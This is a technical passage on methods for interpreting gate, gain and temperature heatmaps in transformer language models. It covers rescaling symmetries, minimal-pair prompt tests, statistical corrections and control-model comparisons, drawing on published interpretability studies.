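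The first token is the extreme case. In Llama-3.1-8B, its norm peaks in layer 2 at 310 times the ordinary size, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026). Outliers like this can reverse a conclusion. The paper calculates each model's effective depth from its residual stream and compares it with a reference value. Only Gemma-3-12b was above the reference in the default measurement, and it fell below when all token vectors were scaled to the same norm. Averages over tokens should therefore be reported both with and without the first token.

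Relative norms have a blind spot too. The 24 degrees in the constructed example is a maximum, and an addition that points exactly along the residual stream doesn't turn it at all. Figliolia and Millidge's architecture removes this parallel part before adding a block's output. The same calculation works as a measurement in ordinary models. With o for the gated output and h for the residual stream it joins, the part at right angles to h is

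o⊥ = o − (o·h / ‖h‖²) h

and ‖o⊥‖/‖h‖ measures the change in direction. The parallel part isn't irrelevant, since it strengthens or weakens what the stream already holds relative to later additions. Csordás and colleagues tracked it with the cosine similarity between each block's output and the residual stream, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In Llama 3.1 70B the cosine was mostly negative through much of the first half, which suggests that those layers were erasing information, and turned positive around the middle.

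Their skipping experiments show that a small relative norm is weak evidence that a layer doesn't matter. Layers in the second half made relatively small additions, and skipping one had little effect on later layers or on the predictions at later tokens. But it changed the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did.

Small differences between norms deserve even more caution. *InTraVisTo* demonstrates its measure on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which wrote a 3 where an 8 belonged when reversing a string of digits. The correct 8 appeared in the feed-forward output four layers from the top. That block accounted for 1.7% of the information flow, which the tool calculates from relative norms, while the other components in the layer each accounted for at least 1.8%. *InTraVisTo* takes this as a sign that the block contributed slightly less than average, but a gap of 0.1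 percentage points in one example can't explain the mistake. Inserting the 8 into the hidden state by hand corrected the swapped digits but made the model add an extra 3 at the end.

### Projecting onto the logit difference

Neither kind of norm distinguishes an addition that favours "are" from one that favours "is". The projection onto the logit difference does. Because the residual stream is a sum, the final logit difference is also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each block. If the final normalisation is RMSNorm, the term for a gated output o is

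(o · δ) / r

where r is the root mean square of the final residual stream. The vector δ is the unembedding vector for "are" minus the one for "is", with each entry multiplied by the normalisation's learned scale. If r keeps the value from the actual run, the terms add up exactly to the model's logit difference.

The sign of the term shows which verb the addition favours, and its size depends on both the norm of o and the angle between o and δ. An addition of length 12 at a right angle to δ contributes nothing, while one of length 8 with a cosine of 0.25 contributes as much as one of length 2 in the direction of δ. Unlike a positive scalar gate, a vector gate can change the term's sign.

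The projection measures only a block's direct effect on the logits. Layer 4 might write a signal that layer 5 converts into a preference for "are", in which case layer 4's own projection could be close to zero. Likewise, only the last column of a heatmap of projections measures direct effects on the verb prediction. What a block adds at "keys" can influence the verb only if a later attention head carries it to "cabinet", and the projection at "keys" omits that route. Patching the gate, which changes its value while the model runs, captures both direct and indirect effects.

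### Why the level of a gain is arbitrary

Norms also solve a problem that no choice of colours can. Take a free gain, meaning one that can be any number, and write the block's output as W_out·a, where a is the vector of hidden units and W_out is the block's last matrix. For any number c other than zero,

g · W_out · a = (c·g) · (W_out / c) · a

Multiplying the gain by c and dividing the output weights (and any output bias) by c does not change the model's behavior on any input. If layer 4 had a free gain of 0.80 and an output of length 10, choosing c = ¼ would give a gain of 0.20 and an output of length 40. The layer would still add a vector of length 8 and every logit would stay the same, but row 4 of the heatmap would go from bright to dark.

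Each layer can have its own scale factor c, so free gains can't be compared between layers. Their sign is also arbitrary, since c can be negative. If the gain varies by token, values within one row can still be compared as ratios, because c multiplies the whole row and cancels when one cell is divided by another. For example, if the gain at "keys" is twice the gain at "the", it stays twice as large for any choice of c.

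The level of a gate after training depends partly on the optimiser's settings. In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) added learned gains to the weight matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. They found that the size of the matrices depends largely on the ratio between the learning rate and the weight decay. When they varied this ratio for the feed-forward matrices, the matrices grew or shrank, the gains moved the opposite way, and the size of the blocks' outputs stayed constant. A heatmap of these gains would therefore change with the training settings even though the blocks contributed the same amount.

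This also matters when comparing gains between models. Bachlechner and colleagues' gains were roughly one divided by the number of layers, which suggests that each layer contributes less in a deeper model. That follows only if the ungated outputs are about as large in the deeper model as in the shallower one.

Gated-output norms solve this problem within a model, since c cancels in the product. Another symmetry makes them hard to compare between models. If the embedding and every block's addition become ten times longer, the normalised copies that the blocks read stay practically the same, and so do the logits. Velikanov and colleagues saw blocks' outputs drift upwards in this way during training when they applied no weight decay to the gains. In the constructed example, this scaling would change the lengths from 8 and 12 to 80 and 120 but leave the relative norms at 0.40 and 0.20, so relative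 norms are better for comparing models.

A temperature has the same ambiguity. The attention score is q·k/(τ√d), so multiplying both τ and the query weights by c leaves every score unchanged. A layer with τ = 0.5 doesn't necessarily have sharper attention than a layer with τ = 1, because its queries might be half as long. Velikanov and colleagues observed a related effect with separate gains on the queries and the keys. Only the product of the two gains affects the scores, and it stayed stable during training while their ratio drifted.

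Some models normalise queries and keys before taking the dot product. The length of the query then no longer depends on the size of its weights, so the weights can't absorb c and the level of τ has a definite meaning. But if the normalisation includes a learned scale, that scale can absorb c, and the level of τ is ambiguous again.

For a sigmoid gate, the symmetry is only approximate, because the gate can't exceed 1. When the gate is small, σ(z) is close to e^z. Since c·e^z = e^(z + ln c), multiplying a small gate by c is nearly the same as adding ln c to its bias. For example, adding ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the bias nearly doubles a gate of 0.02, to 0.039. The same shift takes a gate of 0.40 to 0.57 rather than 0.80, and no shift can double a gate of 0.80.

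High sigmoid values are therefore less arbitrary than low ones, provided the gate varies. A gate that hardly varies can be rescaled almost exactly at any level below the ceiling by adjusting w and b. If the individual channels in GateSkip vary as little as their averages, halving the gates from about 0.69 to about 0.35 and doubling the output weights would leave the model's behavior almost unchanged.

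Figliolia and Millidge's architecture removes much of the ambiguity. It scales each block's output to a standard length before multiplying it by a learned constant and a gate between 0 and 1, so larger output weights can't compensate for a lower gate. A larger constant still can, so the number to plot is the product of the constant and the gate. This product can be compared between layers because it gives the size of the block's addition relative to the residual stream.

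### What a temperature does to attention

Even when a temperature's level is well defined, its effect depends on the scores. With two tokens, the larger attention weight is σ(Δ/τ), where Δ is the gap between their scores before division by τ. The table shows the effect of lowering τ from 1 to 0.5.

| Score gap Δ | Larger weight at τ = 1 | Larger weight at τ = 0.5 | Entropy at τ = 1 (bits) | Entropy at τ = 0.5 (bits) |
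|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.840 | 0.527 |
| 5 | 0.993 | >0.999 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Halving τ makes a substantial difference only at the gap of 1. At a gap of 0.1, the head hardly distinguishes the tokens at either temperature, and at a gap of 5, it already attends almost entirely to one token before τ is halved. A heatmap of τ would show the same change of colour in all three cases.

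Attention entropy measures the concentration itself, so it makes sense to plot it beside τ. It is −Σ αᵢ log₂ αᵢ, where the αᵢ are a head's attention weights at one token. It is 0 when one token receives everything and log₂ n when n tokens receive equal shares. Since this maximum rises along the text, comparing columns requires dividing the entropy by log₂ n from the second token onwards. (At the first token, the entropy is always 0.)

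Entropy doesn't identify which token receives the attention, so a head that uses the first token as an attention sink can look as focused as one that attends to the subject of the sentence. Averaging over heads can also hide a mixture of sharp and diffuse ones. Low entropy may also be due to large gaps between scores rather than to the temperature. To check, a researcher can save the scores before division by τ, recompute the weights using the layer's average τ, and compare the two entropies. If they are almost equal, the temperature at that token had little effect on how concentrated the attention was, even if its value stands out in the heatmap.

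### Averaging over channels

A vector gate's average over channels can stay constant while the addition changes a lot. If a block outputs 10 and 1 in two channels, gates of 0.9 and 0.1 produce an addition of 9 and 0.1, with a norm of about 9. Gates of 0.1 and 0.9 produce 1 and 0.9, with a norm of about 1.3. The average gate is 0.5 in both cases.

Multiplying the average gate by the norm of the ungated output doesn't distinguish the two cases, since the result is about 5 in both. The gate has to be applied channel by channel before the norm is taken. A useful summary is the effective gate, ‖g ⊙ o‖/‖o‖, where o is now the output before gating. It is about 0.90 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, and for a positive scalar gate it equals the gate value. It still depends on the level of the gate, so the rescaling problem applies to it too.

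In SwiGLU blocks, the signs that cancel in an average are partly arbitrary. A hidden unit's activation is its gate value multiplied by a second factor. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of the unit's output weights and of its input weights for the second factor leaves its behaviour unchanged. However, the flip reverses the sign of the activation. If two units both have activations of 3, their average is 3, but flipping one of them makes the average 0 without changing the function the model computes. Averaging absolute values avoids this problem, but the sizes are also partly arbitrary, because doubling the second factor and halving the unit's output weights leaves its behaviour unchanged too.

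### Choosing the colour scale

A global colour scale covers the whole heatmap, while a per-layer scale stretches each row separately. With free gains, a global scale uses most of its range to show arbitrary differences between rows. It is also poorly suited to gates like GateSkip's, whose values differ very little within a row. A per-layer scale brings out the pattern within each row, but it makes a row running from 0.690 to 0.692 look as variable as one running from 0.1 to 0.9.

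Positive gains are better compared as logarithms. Multiplying a row by c adds ln c to every logarithm in it, so subtracting the row's mean logarithm removes c exactly. All the rows can then share one colour scale, and a nearly constant row stays nearly uniform in colour, unlike with a per-layer scale. A narrow strip beside the heatmap can show the row averages, so that readers can still see when a sigmoid gate is close to 0 or 1 throughout.

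The same adjustment helps with the constructed example, where layer 4's gate value of 0.80 is 1.6 times its average over ordinary text. If layer 6's average were 0.25, its value of 0.40 would also be 1.6 times its average. The two values would then be equally unusual for their layers, although one is twice the other.

Outliers need separate treatment. If the first token's norm is 310 times that of the others, including it on a linear scale squeezes the rest of the heatmap into the lowest 0.3% of the range, or about one shade out of 256. The first column should have its own scale, or the shared scale should stop below its values, with a note in the caption.

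### What to plot and record

No single heatmap supports every comparison, but a few together cover most of them.

| Plot | Comparison it supports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gate or gain, relative to its row's average | Tokens within a layer | Size of the gated content |
| Norm of the gated output | Blocks within one model | Size of the residual stream; direction |
| That norm relative to the residual stream | Layers, tokens and models | Whether the addition affects the prediction |
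| Projection on the logit difference, last token only | Direct support for one answer over another | Effects through later layers |
| Attention entropy beside τ | Concentration across layers and tokens | Which token receives the attention |

All of these can be computed from the same forward pass if the researcher saves vectors rather than averages. For each block and token, the researcher needs the full gate, the output before gating and the residual stream just before the addition. For temperatures, the researcher needs τ and each head's scores before division by τ. With six layers and five tokens, these data take very little storage, and anyone can recompute the norms, cosines and projections later with a different formula.

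A study should also record the weights and training settings. Without the norm of W_out, a reader can't tell whether a low gain accompanies large output weights. The gate's initial value, the learning rate and the weight decay help show how much of the gate's level comes from training choices. For temperatures, the study should also record whether the model normalises queries and keys. Each heatmap's caption should give the range of its colour scale and describe how the plot treats the first token.

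## Testing whether a pattern holds beyond one prompt

In the constructed example, layer 4's gate is 0.80 at "cabinet", well above its average of 0.50. The specific word could raise the gate, but so could its other properties. "Cabinet" is a fairly uncommon singular noun. It is the fifth and last token in a phrase about household objects, at a point where the subject is plural and a verb is due next. One prompt can't separate these possible causes because they all occur in the same heatmap column.

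The pattern in the first column could be due to "The" being a very common word or to its position, since the first token often behaves unusually whatever the word is. In a test of deleting random tokens, Li excluded the first four positions so that attention sinks would not distort the result.

### Changing one property at a time

To separate these explanations, a researcher can change the prompt in one respect and record the gate again.

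| Possible cause of the high gate at "cabinet" | Prompts to compare with "The keys to the cabinet" |
|---|---|
| The word itself | "The keys to the drawer" |
| Its frequency | The same phrase with much rarer and much commoner nouns |
| Part of speech | "The keys to the old", where an adjective comes fifth |
| Its place in the sentence | "The guard opened the cabinet", where no verb is due |
| Its position, or its distance from the first token | The same phrase after openings of different lengths |
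| The topic | "The roads to the village" |
| The number of the subject | "The key to the cabinet" |

The prompts with "key" and "keys" form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied agreement with pairs such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", measuring how much probability moved from plural verbs to singular ones. This kind of check should come first, because a model that gets the verb wrong may not be processing number at all.

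Later tokens can't affect earlier gates in a decoder, so the gate at "The" is identical in both prompts, while the gates at "key" and "keys" belong to different words. The columns to compare are those after the noun, where the words match but the gates can differ. The two nouns must also have the same number of tokens, or the later columns won't line up.

A single pair still confounds number with any other difference between "key" and "keys", such as frequency. Using many nouns averages out most of these differences. Almost any substitution will change the gate value a little, so some pairs should also change the subject but keep its number, for example from "keys" to "locks". In the original prompt, the subject is plural and also differs in number from the nearest noun, so either property could explain the pattern. Crossing "key" and "keys" with "cabinet" and "cabinets" gives four prompts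 that separate these explanations.

The effect of position is harder to isolate because adding an opening to the prompt also changes the context. Varying the opening's wording while keeping its length fixed shows the effect of context, and varying its length shows the effect of position. Some signals, such as Zhang and colleagues' inverse temperature, depend on position by design.

### Splitting the variance

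With enough of these prompts, the researcher can divide the gate's variance among word, position and context. In the constructed example, suppose the researcher records layer 4's gate at "cabinet" and "drawer" in two kinds of sentence, always at the fifth token. The noun either ends a subject phrase, so a verb should come next, or is the object of a verb, as in "The guard opened the cabinet".

| Average gate in layer 4 (invented numbers) | "cabinet" | "drawer" |
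|---|---|---|
| End of a subject phrase | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Object of a verb | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The overall mean is 0.55. The context moves the gate 0.07 above or below this mean, and the word moves it 0.02. Squaring these effects and adding them up over the four cells gives 0.0196 for context and 0.0016 for word, so context accounts for 92% of the variance and word for 8%. Position accounts for none because it never changes.

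In this table, the two effects add up exactly. In real gates, they will usually leave a remainder, for example because one word raises the gate only in subject phrases. This remainder is an interaction between word and context, not measurement noise, because a model with no random components produces the same gate values every time it processes the same text.

Layer can be added as another factor, but each layer's average gate level is partly arbitrary, so the researcher should subtract it first. A claim of specialisation depends on the variance explained by the interaction between layer and context. If the ends of subject phrases raised the gate equally in all six layers, context would explain a lot of variance without distinguishing layer 4 from the others.

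### Four prompts and a claim about token identity

A recent paper shows why this kind of test is needed. Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, describe a model that runs one group of layers over the text several times, with the same weights on each pass. After each pass, the update is

h′ = g ⊙ h + (1 − g) ⊙ o

where o is the output of the shared layers. Because a gate of 1 keeps the old vector and a gate of 0 replaces it, low gates let through more of the new output.

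The heatmaps cover four prompts, with a row for each of six passes and a column for each token. Each cell shows the gate averaged over its channels, on a colour scale from 0.70 to 1.00, with brighter cells for lower values. Columns that are bright on the first pass tend to be bright on the sixth too. In "The old man sat by the", the words "man" and "sat" are brighter than "the" and "by". Hegazy and colleagues conclude that token identity affects the gate more than pass number does.

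The stable columns are evidence against each pass selecting different tokens. But each column's word, position and preceding text are all fixed, and any of these could make it stable. The design also makes stability more likely, because on every pass the gate receives the same copy of the token's vector, taken before the first pass. That copy already contains information about earlier tokens.

Testing whether token identity drives the gate would require prompts that put the same tokens at several positions and in several contexts, and different tokens in the same place. If token identity does drive the gate, it should account for more of the variance in gate values than position and context do, including on texts not used to form the hypothesis.

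Hegazy and colleagues' other measurements on validation data don't answer this question. They attributed 59% of the variance in the gate's pre-sigmoid value to the current vector on the first pass, rising to 74% on the sixth, and the rest to the fixed copy. But both vectors mix word, position and context. They also grouped tokens by frequency, but they compared the groups' prediction losses rather than their gates. Their claim that gates rise over the later passes has better support, because the average gate on the validation data rose from about 0.82 on the second and third passes to 0.87 on the sixth.

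The range of values in the heatmaps may partly reflect the gate's initial bias. The bias began at +4, which gives gate values of about 0.98. In a smaller model, Hegazy and colleagues also tried biases of +2, 0 and −2, which give values of about 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. The final losses were all between 3.141 and 3.160, so the initial bias had little effect on prediction quality. It could still have a large effect on the heatmap, because models with similar losses can have different gate values. Plotting all four models on the same prompts would show whether the bright columns depend on the initial bias.

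### From a few prompts to a corpus

Li treats similar pictures more cautiously, as illustrations rather than quantitative metrics. The pictures cover five prompts, which are a story, a technical sentence, a line of dialogue, a factual statement and a question. The evidence that the gates depend on token type comes from averages over a million-token test set.

In all four gated models, function words such as "the" and "of" had lower average gate values (0.14 to 0.18) than content words (0.21 to 0.28). Whitespace had the highest averages (0.27 to 0.46). Newlines averaged below 0.18 in three models but 0.27 in the fourth, about the same as content words in that model. Li trained each design only once, so some of these differences may be due to the random starting weights.

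The averages are much better evidence of a pattern than five heatmaps, but they don't show that word type causes it, because function words are also more frequent than content words and occur in different contexts. All the texts came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so the pattern could differ in other kinds of writing.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what individual neurons in BERT's final layer represent by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the apparent pattern depended on the dataset. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets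 would have had a clear but misleading account of the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how common this was using 624,712 sentences from four corpora. Annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences in a set were the top-activating ones or chosen at random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 80% |
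| Top activations of a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so most of the patterns were real features of the sets. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had 2.5 different ones on average. Patterns were also just as common for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by noting that each corpus covers a narrow range of sentences and that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other.

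The same could happen with a scalar gate. In g = σ(w·h + b), the tokens with the highest gates are those whose vectors h lie furthest along the direction w. If the highest-gate tokens in a corpus have something in common, the top tokens for a random w might too. An easy check is to rank the saved token vectors along several random directions, mix those lists with the real one, and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to look for patterns. The illusion may be weaker for gates, since Bolukbasi and colleagues studied vectors for whole sentences and checked earlier layers only informally.

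They also found patterns that did hold across corpora. They divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each word occurred in each band. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the count rose steadily with activation in all four corpora or fell steadily in all four, which would almost never happen by chance. This method would work well for gates because it uses all the values, not only the highest.

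Later researchers have tried to avoid the illusion by using more varied text. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), each set of prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of text datasets. The researchers acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

### Why some cells pass by chance

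More data doesn't help much if the researcher tests every cell and reports only the ones that stand out. Suppose a six-layer model has three signals in each layer (a gain, a temperature and a feed-forward gate), and someone compares plural and singular prompts at ten tokens. This gives 180 cells. If grammatical number affected none of them, about 9 would still pass a test at the 5% level. Neighbouring cells also tend to be correlated, so the false positives may form clusters that look like a real pattern.

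Neuroscientists demonstrated this problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people. Standard methods, without a correction for the number of comparisons, identified parts of its brain as responding to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and summarised each layer's activations as principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then tested whether each component correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several cells in the resulting grid of layers and components were significant, although the model had learned nothing.

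The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 180 cells and 200 minimal pairs, it raises the t-value (the average difference divided by its standard error) needed for significance from about 2.0 to about 3.7. The correction is stricter than necessary when the cells are correlated.

A permutation test takes the correlation into account. In a random half of the pairs, roughly, the researcher swaps the labels "plural" and "singular" for all 180 cells at once, recalculates every t-value and notes the largest, ignoring signs. After B such shuffles, the p-value for an observed cell is

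p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of shuffles whose largest t-value was at least as large as the observed one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the same formula to compare trained networks with random ones. It also shows the limits of correcting for multiple tests. Simple classifiers could predict sentiment from every layer of the real BERT much better than by guessing. But when the researchers compared each layer with the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies, none was significantly better.

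### Testing the hypothesis on fresh prompts

Researchers can avoid most of the penalty for multiple tests by choosing one hypothesis in advance. They can explore a first set of prompts however they like, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its statistical recommendations. But before recording any gates on new prompts, they should write down which layer, signal and token they will test, which comparison they will make, which prompts they will exclude, and how large a difference would matter.

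Li chose the threshold for deleting tokens on 100 validation sequences and fixed it before the final test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used 600 prompts to find the mechanism behind each variant of a task and another 200 to test it.

Testing on new prompts also corrects for selection bias. Someone noticed layer 4's gate at "cabinet" because it was unusually bright, and the brightest of many cells is usually bright partly because of peculiarities of the prompt. In the constructed example, the layer-4 gate averages 0.62 on nouns before a verb in new sentences, compared with 0.80 in the original prompt. That is still well above the average of 0.50 over all tokens.

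"Before a verb" needs a careful definition because a decoder has no access to the next token. The gate at "cabinet" would be the same if the next word were "door". The gate can respond to earlier context that makes a verb likely, so the researcher should select sentences by what comes before the noun.

### Counting prompts, not tokens

Two hundred prompts of ten tokens give 2,000 gate values for each layer, but these aren't 2,000 independent observations. Tokens in the same prompt share a topic and much of their context. If each prompt has m tokens and the correlation between gates in the same prompt is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

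1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten tokens per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 within each prompt, the factor is 3.7, so the 2,000 tokens provide as much information as about 540 independent ones. If all 200 prompts begin with "The", they provide only one observation at the first token.

The simplest solution is to reduce each prompt, or each minimal pair, to a single number. In the constructed example, that number is layer 4's gate value at the last noun when the subject is plural, minus its value when the subject is singular. Over 200 pairs, the average difference is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10. The standard error is therefore 0.10/√200, or about 0.007, which gives a t-value of about 1.4, below the 2.0 required for a single planned test.

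A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the average difference without assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution. The researcher draws 200 pairs at random, with replacement, from the original 200, averages their differences, and repeats this several thousand times. In the constructed example, the middle 95% of these averages would run from about −0.004 to 0.024. The bootstrap reuses the saved gates, so it requires no further runs of the model.

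The gate therefore varies with the kind of position, but not reliably with whether the subject is singular or plural. It is 0.12 higher than average at nouns where a verb is due, while the subject's grammatical number probably changes it by no more than about 0.02. Number may still have a very small effect, but an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 would require nearly 800 pairs.

This result weakens the original reason for linking layer 4 to agreement, but it doesn't rule out the link. The feed-forward block could write different vectors for plural and singular subjects while its gate stayed the same.

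The standard deviation, 0.10, is ten times the average difference, so changing "keys" to "key" often moves the gate noticeably in one direction or the other. If changing "keys" to "locks" produces just as much variation, word choice probably explains the variation. Otherwise, grammatical number might raise the gate in some types of sentence and lower it in others, with the two effects mostly canceling out in the overall average.

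### Using more than one template

Researchers often generate minimal pairs from a template, such as "The [noun] to the [noun]", but 200 pairs from one template may reveal little about other sentences. The best evidence on this comes from studies of circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform a task.

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences built from several templates and identified the circuit that GPT-2 small used for subject-verb agreement in each one. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* similarly found variants of a single task where neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other.

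Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found rewording less disruptive in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in at least one circuit. The overlap averaged 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, but only 0.56 between circuits from 100 bootstrap samples of the original prompts. This result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, which they considered too simple. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where language models rated texts, the overlap in components stayed above 45% after rewording, even though specific connections changed.

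*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared attention heads that GPT-2 small used in two versions of a task and found that the same component can work differently when the template changes. Similarly, a gate could be high in two templates for different reasons.

Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect, so even a real effect can look much larger or smaller on a single prompt than it is on average. They recommend reporting how much the circuits found in different bootstrap samples overlap, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A similar check for heatmaps would list the ten brightest cells in each bootstrap sample and report how much the lists overlap.

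The researcher should report a gate's difference between plural and singular subjects separately for each template. If the claim is meant to cover new wordings, the bootstrap should draw whole templates first and then pairs within them. With only two or three templates, the result would be very uncertain however many pairs each contained, so ten templates with 20 pairs each would be a better use of 200 pairs than a single template.

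## Comparing the gates with those of control models

A gate pattern can hold across many prompts and templates and still be unrelated to what the layer computes. In the constructed example, layer 4's gate averages 0.62 at nouns where a verb is due, compared with 0.50 over all tokens. This difference could come from a learned function, the architecture, the gate's starting value or the random starting weights. Control models can separate these explanations because each differs from the original in one respect, whereas adding prompts only tests the same trained model again.

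### How a layer profile can arise without a function

The architecture alone can make layers look different. The residual stream h tends to grow with depth, so w·h in the gate g = σ(w·h + b) tends to grow too, even if w is random, unless the model normalises h first. Suppose b is 0 and w·h is typically about ±0.5 in layer 1 and ±2 in layer 6. The gates then range from about 0.38 to 0.62 in layer 1 and from 0.12 to 0.88 in layer 6. A heatmap would make the deeper layer look more selective, even though the gate is untrained.

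Random gates can also produce token patterns. A token's embedding stays in the residual stream as later blocks add to it, so the same word tends to have a similar vector, and therefore a similar gate, wherever it occurs. This could make the column for "the" dark in many prompts.

Initialisation matters because training may never move a gate far from its starting value. Hegazy and colleagues reached nearly equal losses from four different starting biases, which suggests that the loss may depend little on the gate's level. Training may also end before the gate has had time to move far.

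Regularisation can also create a profile. If training penalises high gates, as in GateSkip, the profile partly reflects the sizes of the blocks' output weights, because larger weights can make up for a lower gate. Weight decay on w pulls the gates at different tokens closer together, and weight decay on b pulls them towards 0.5.

The optimiser has its own effect. For a gain g with loss L, the gradient is

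∂L/∂g = (∂L/∂h′) · f(h)

so it depends on the length of the block's output f(h) as well as on whether that output helps. With plain gradient descent, gains on long outputs would tend to move furthest. Adam, the most common optimiser for transformers, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. This removes much of the difference, but it also means that a tiny gradient that always has the same sign can move a gain about as far as a large one. A gain far from its starting value therefore doesn't have to belong to an important layer.

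### What each control can rule out

The "backbone" in this table is everything in the model except the gates. A seed is the number that determines the random starting weights and often the order of the training texts.

| Control model | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained gates in the trained model | The pattern comes from the backbone's vectors and would appear with any gate weights |
| Gates trained on a random, frozen backbone | The gates pick up the pattern from simple properties of the text, without learned processing |
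| Other seeds | The pattern is an accident of one training run |
| Other initial gate values | The gate's level is left over from the start of training |
| One static gate per layer | The model benefits from rescaled layers, not from gates that vary by token |
| One gate shared across layers | The rows differ because the token's state differs, not because each layer learned its own gate |
| No gate, same parameter count | The model improved because it has more parameters |

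The first four controls test where the pattern comes from, so the researcher compares heatmaps. A static gate has no token pattern, and a model without gates has no heatmap, so in those cases the researcher compares the loss. When layers share a gate, the researcher can compare both heatmaps and loss.

In the constructed example, suppose the researcher measures the same difference in six control models. This difference is a layer's average gate at nouns where a verb is due, minus that layer's average gate over ordinary text.

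| Model (invented numbers) | Layer with the largest difference | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.12 |
| Untrained gates | 2 | 0.02 |
| Gates trained on a random backbone | 6 | 0.05 |
| Second seed | 3 | 0.11 |
| Third seed | 4 | 0.13 |
| Fourth seed | 5 | 0.10 |
| Gate bias started at 2 instead of 0 | 4 | 0.04 |

Untrained gates hardly show the pattern, so training the gates matters. With a random backbone the difference is 0.05, so simple cues, such as the word being a noun, could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. The pattern appears with every seed but not always in the same layer. It is therefore reasonable to claim that a middle layer in this kind of model raises its gate where a verb is due, but the claim that layer 4 does so should be limited to one training run.

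The last row is less damaging than it looks. A gate rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when the input to its sigmoid rises by 0.49. If the layer's average gate is 0.88 because its bias started at 2, the same increase in input raises the gate only to 0.92. Models with different initial gate values should therefore be compared by their sigmoid inputs.

If the layer with the largest difference were random, it would be layer 4 in all three new seeds only once in 216 times. But all the seeds share an architecture, so even perfect agreement between them could mean that the architecture favours layer 4. The untrained gates and the random backbone control for this possibility.

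### Randomisation tests

Work on image classifiers made it standard to check explanations of trained networks against those of random ones. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its apparent relevance to the classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

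Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but maps made with guided backpropagation did not, even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were included, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explain that these maps roughly multiply the gradient by the input, and the structure of the input dominates the product.

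A heatmap of gated-output norms has the same weakness. If the vectors being gated have much larger norms at nouns, nouns will look bright with almost any gate. Recomputing the heatmap with random gate weights would show this.

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on them, which requires memorising the labels. They then compared the maps with those from normally trained networks. A similar test for language models would be to train one on text with the words shuffled within each sentence. Shuffling would preserve word frequency and topic but not grammar, so a gate pattern that also appeared in this model would be poor evidence of a grammatical function.

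Similar tests on language models have mostly examined sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. A large language model then described when each latent was active, and a scoring task measured how well the description predicted the latent's activations.

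In many settings, the latents from random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a negative control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the scores fell nearly to chance. A consistent vector for each token was apparently enough to produce latents that looked interpretable. However, latents in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random models mostly continued to respond to only one or a few.

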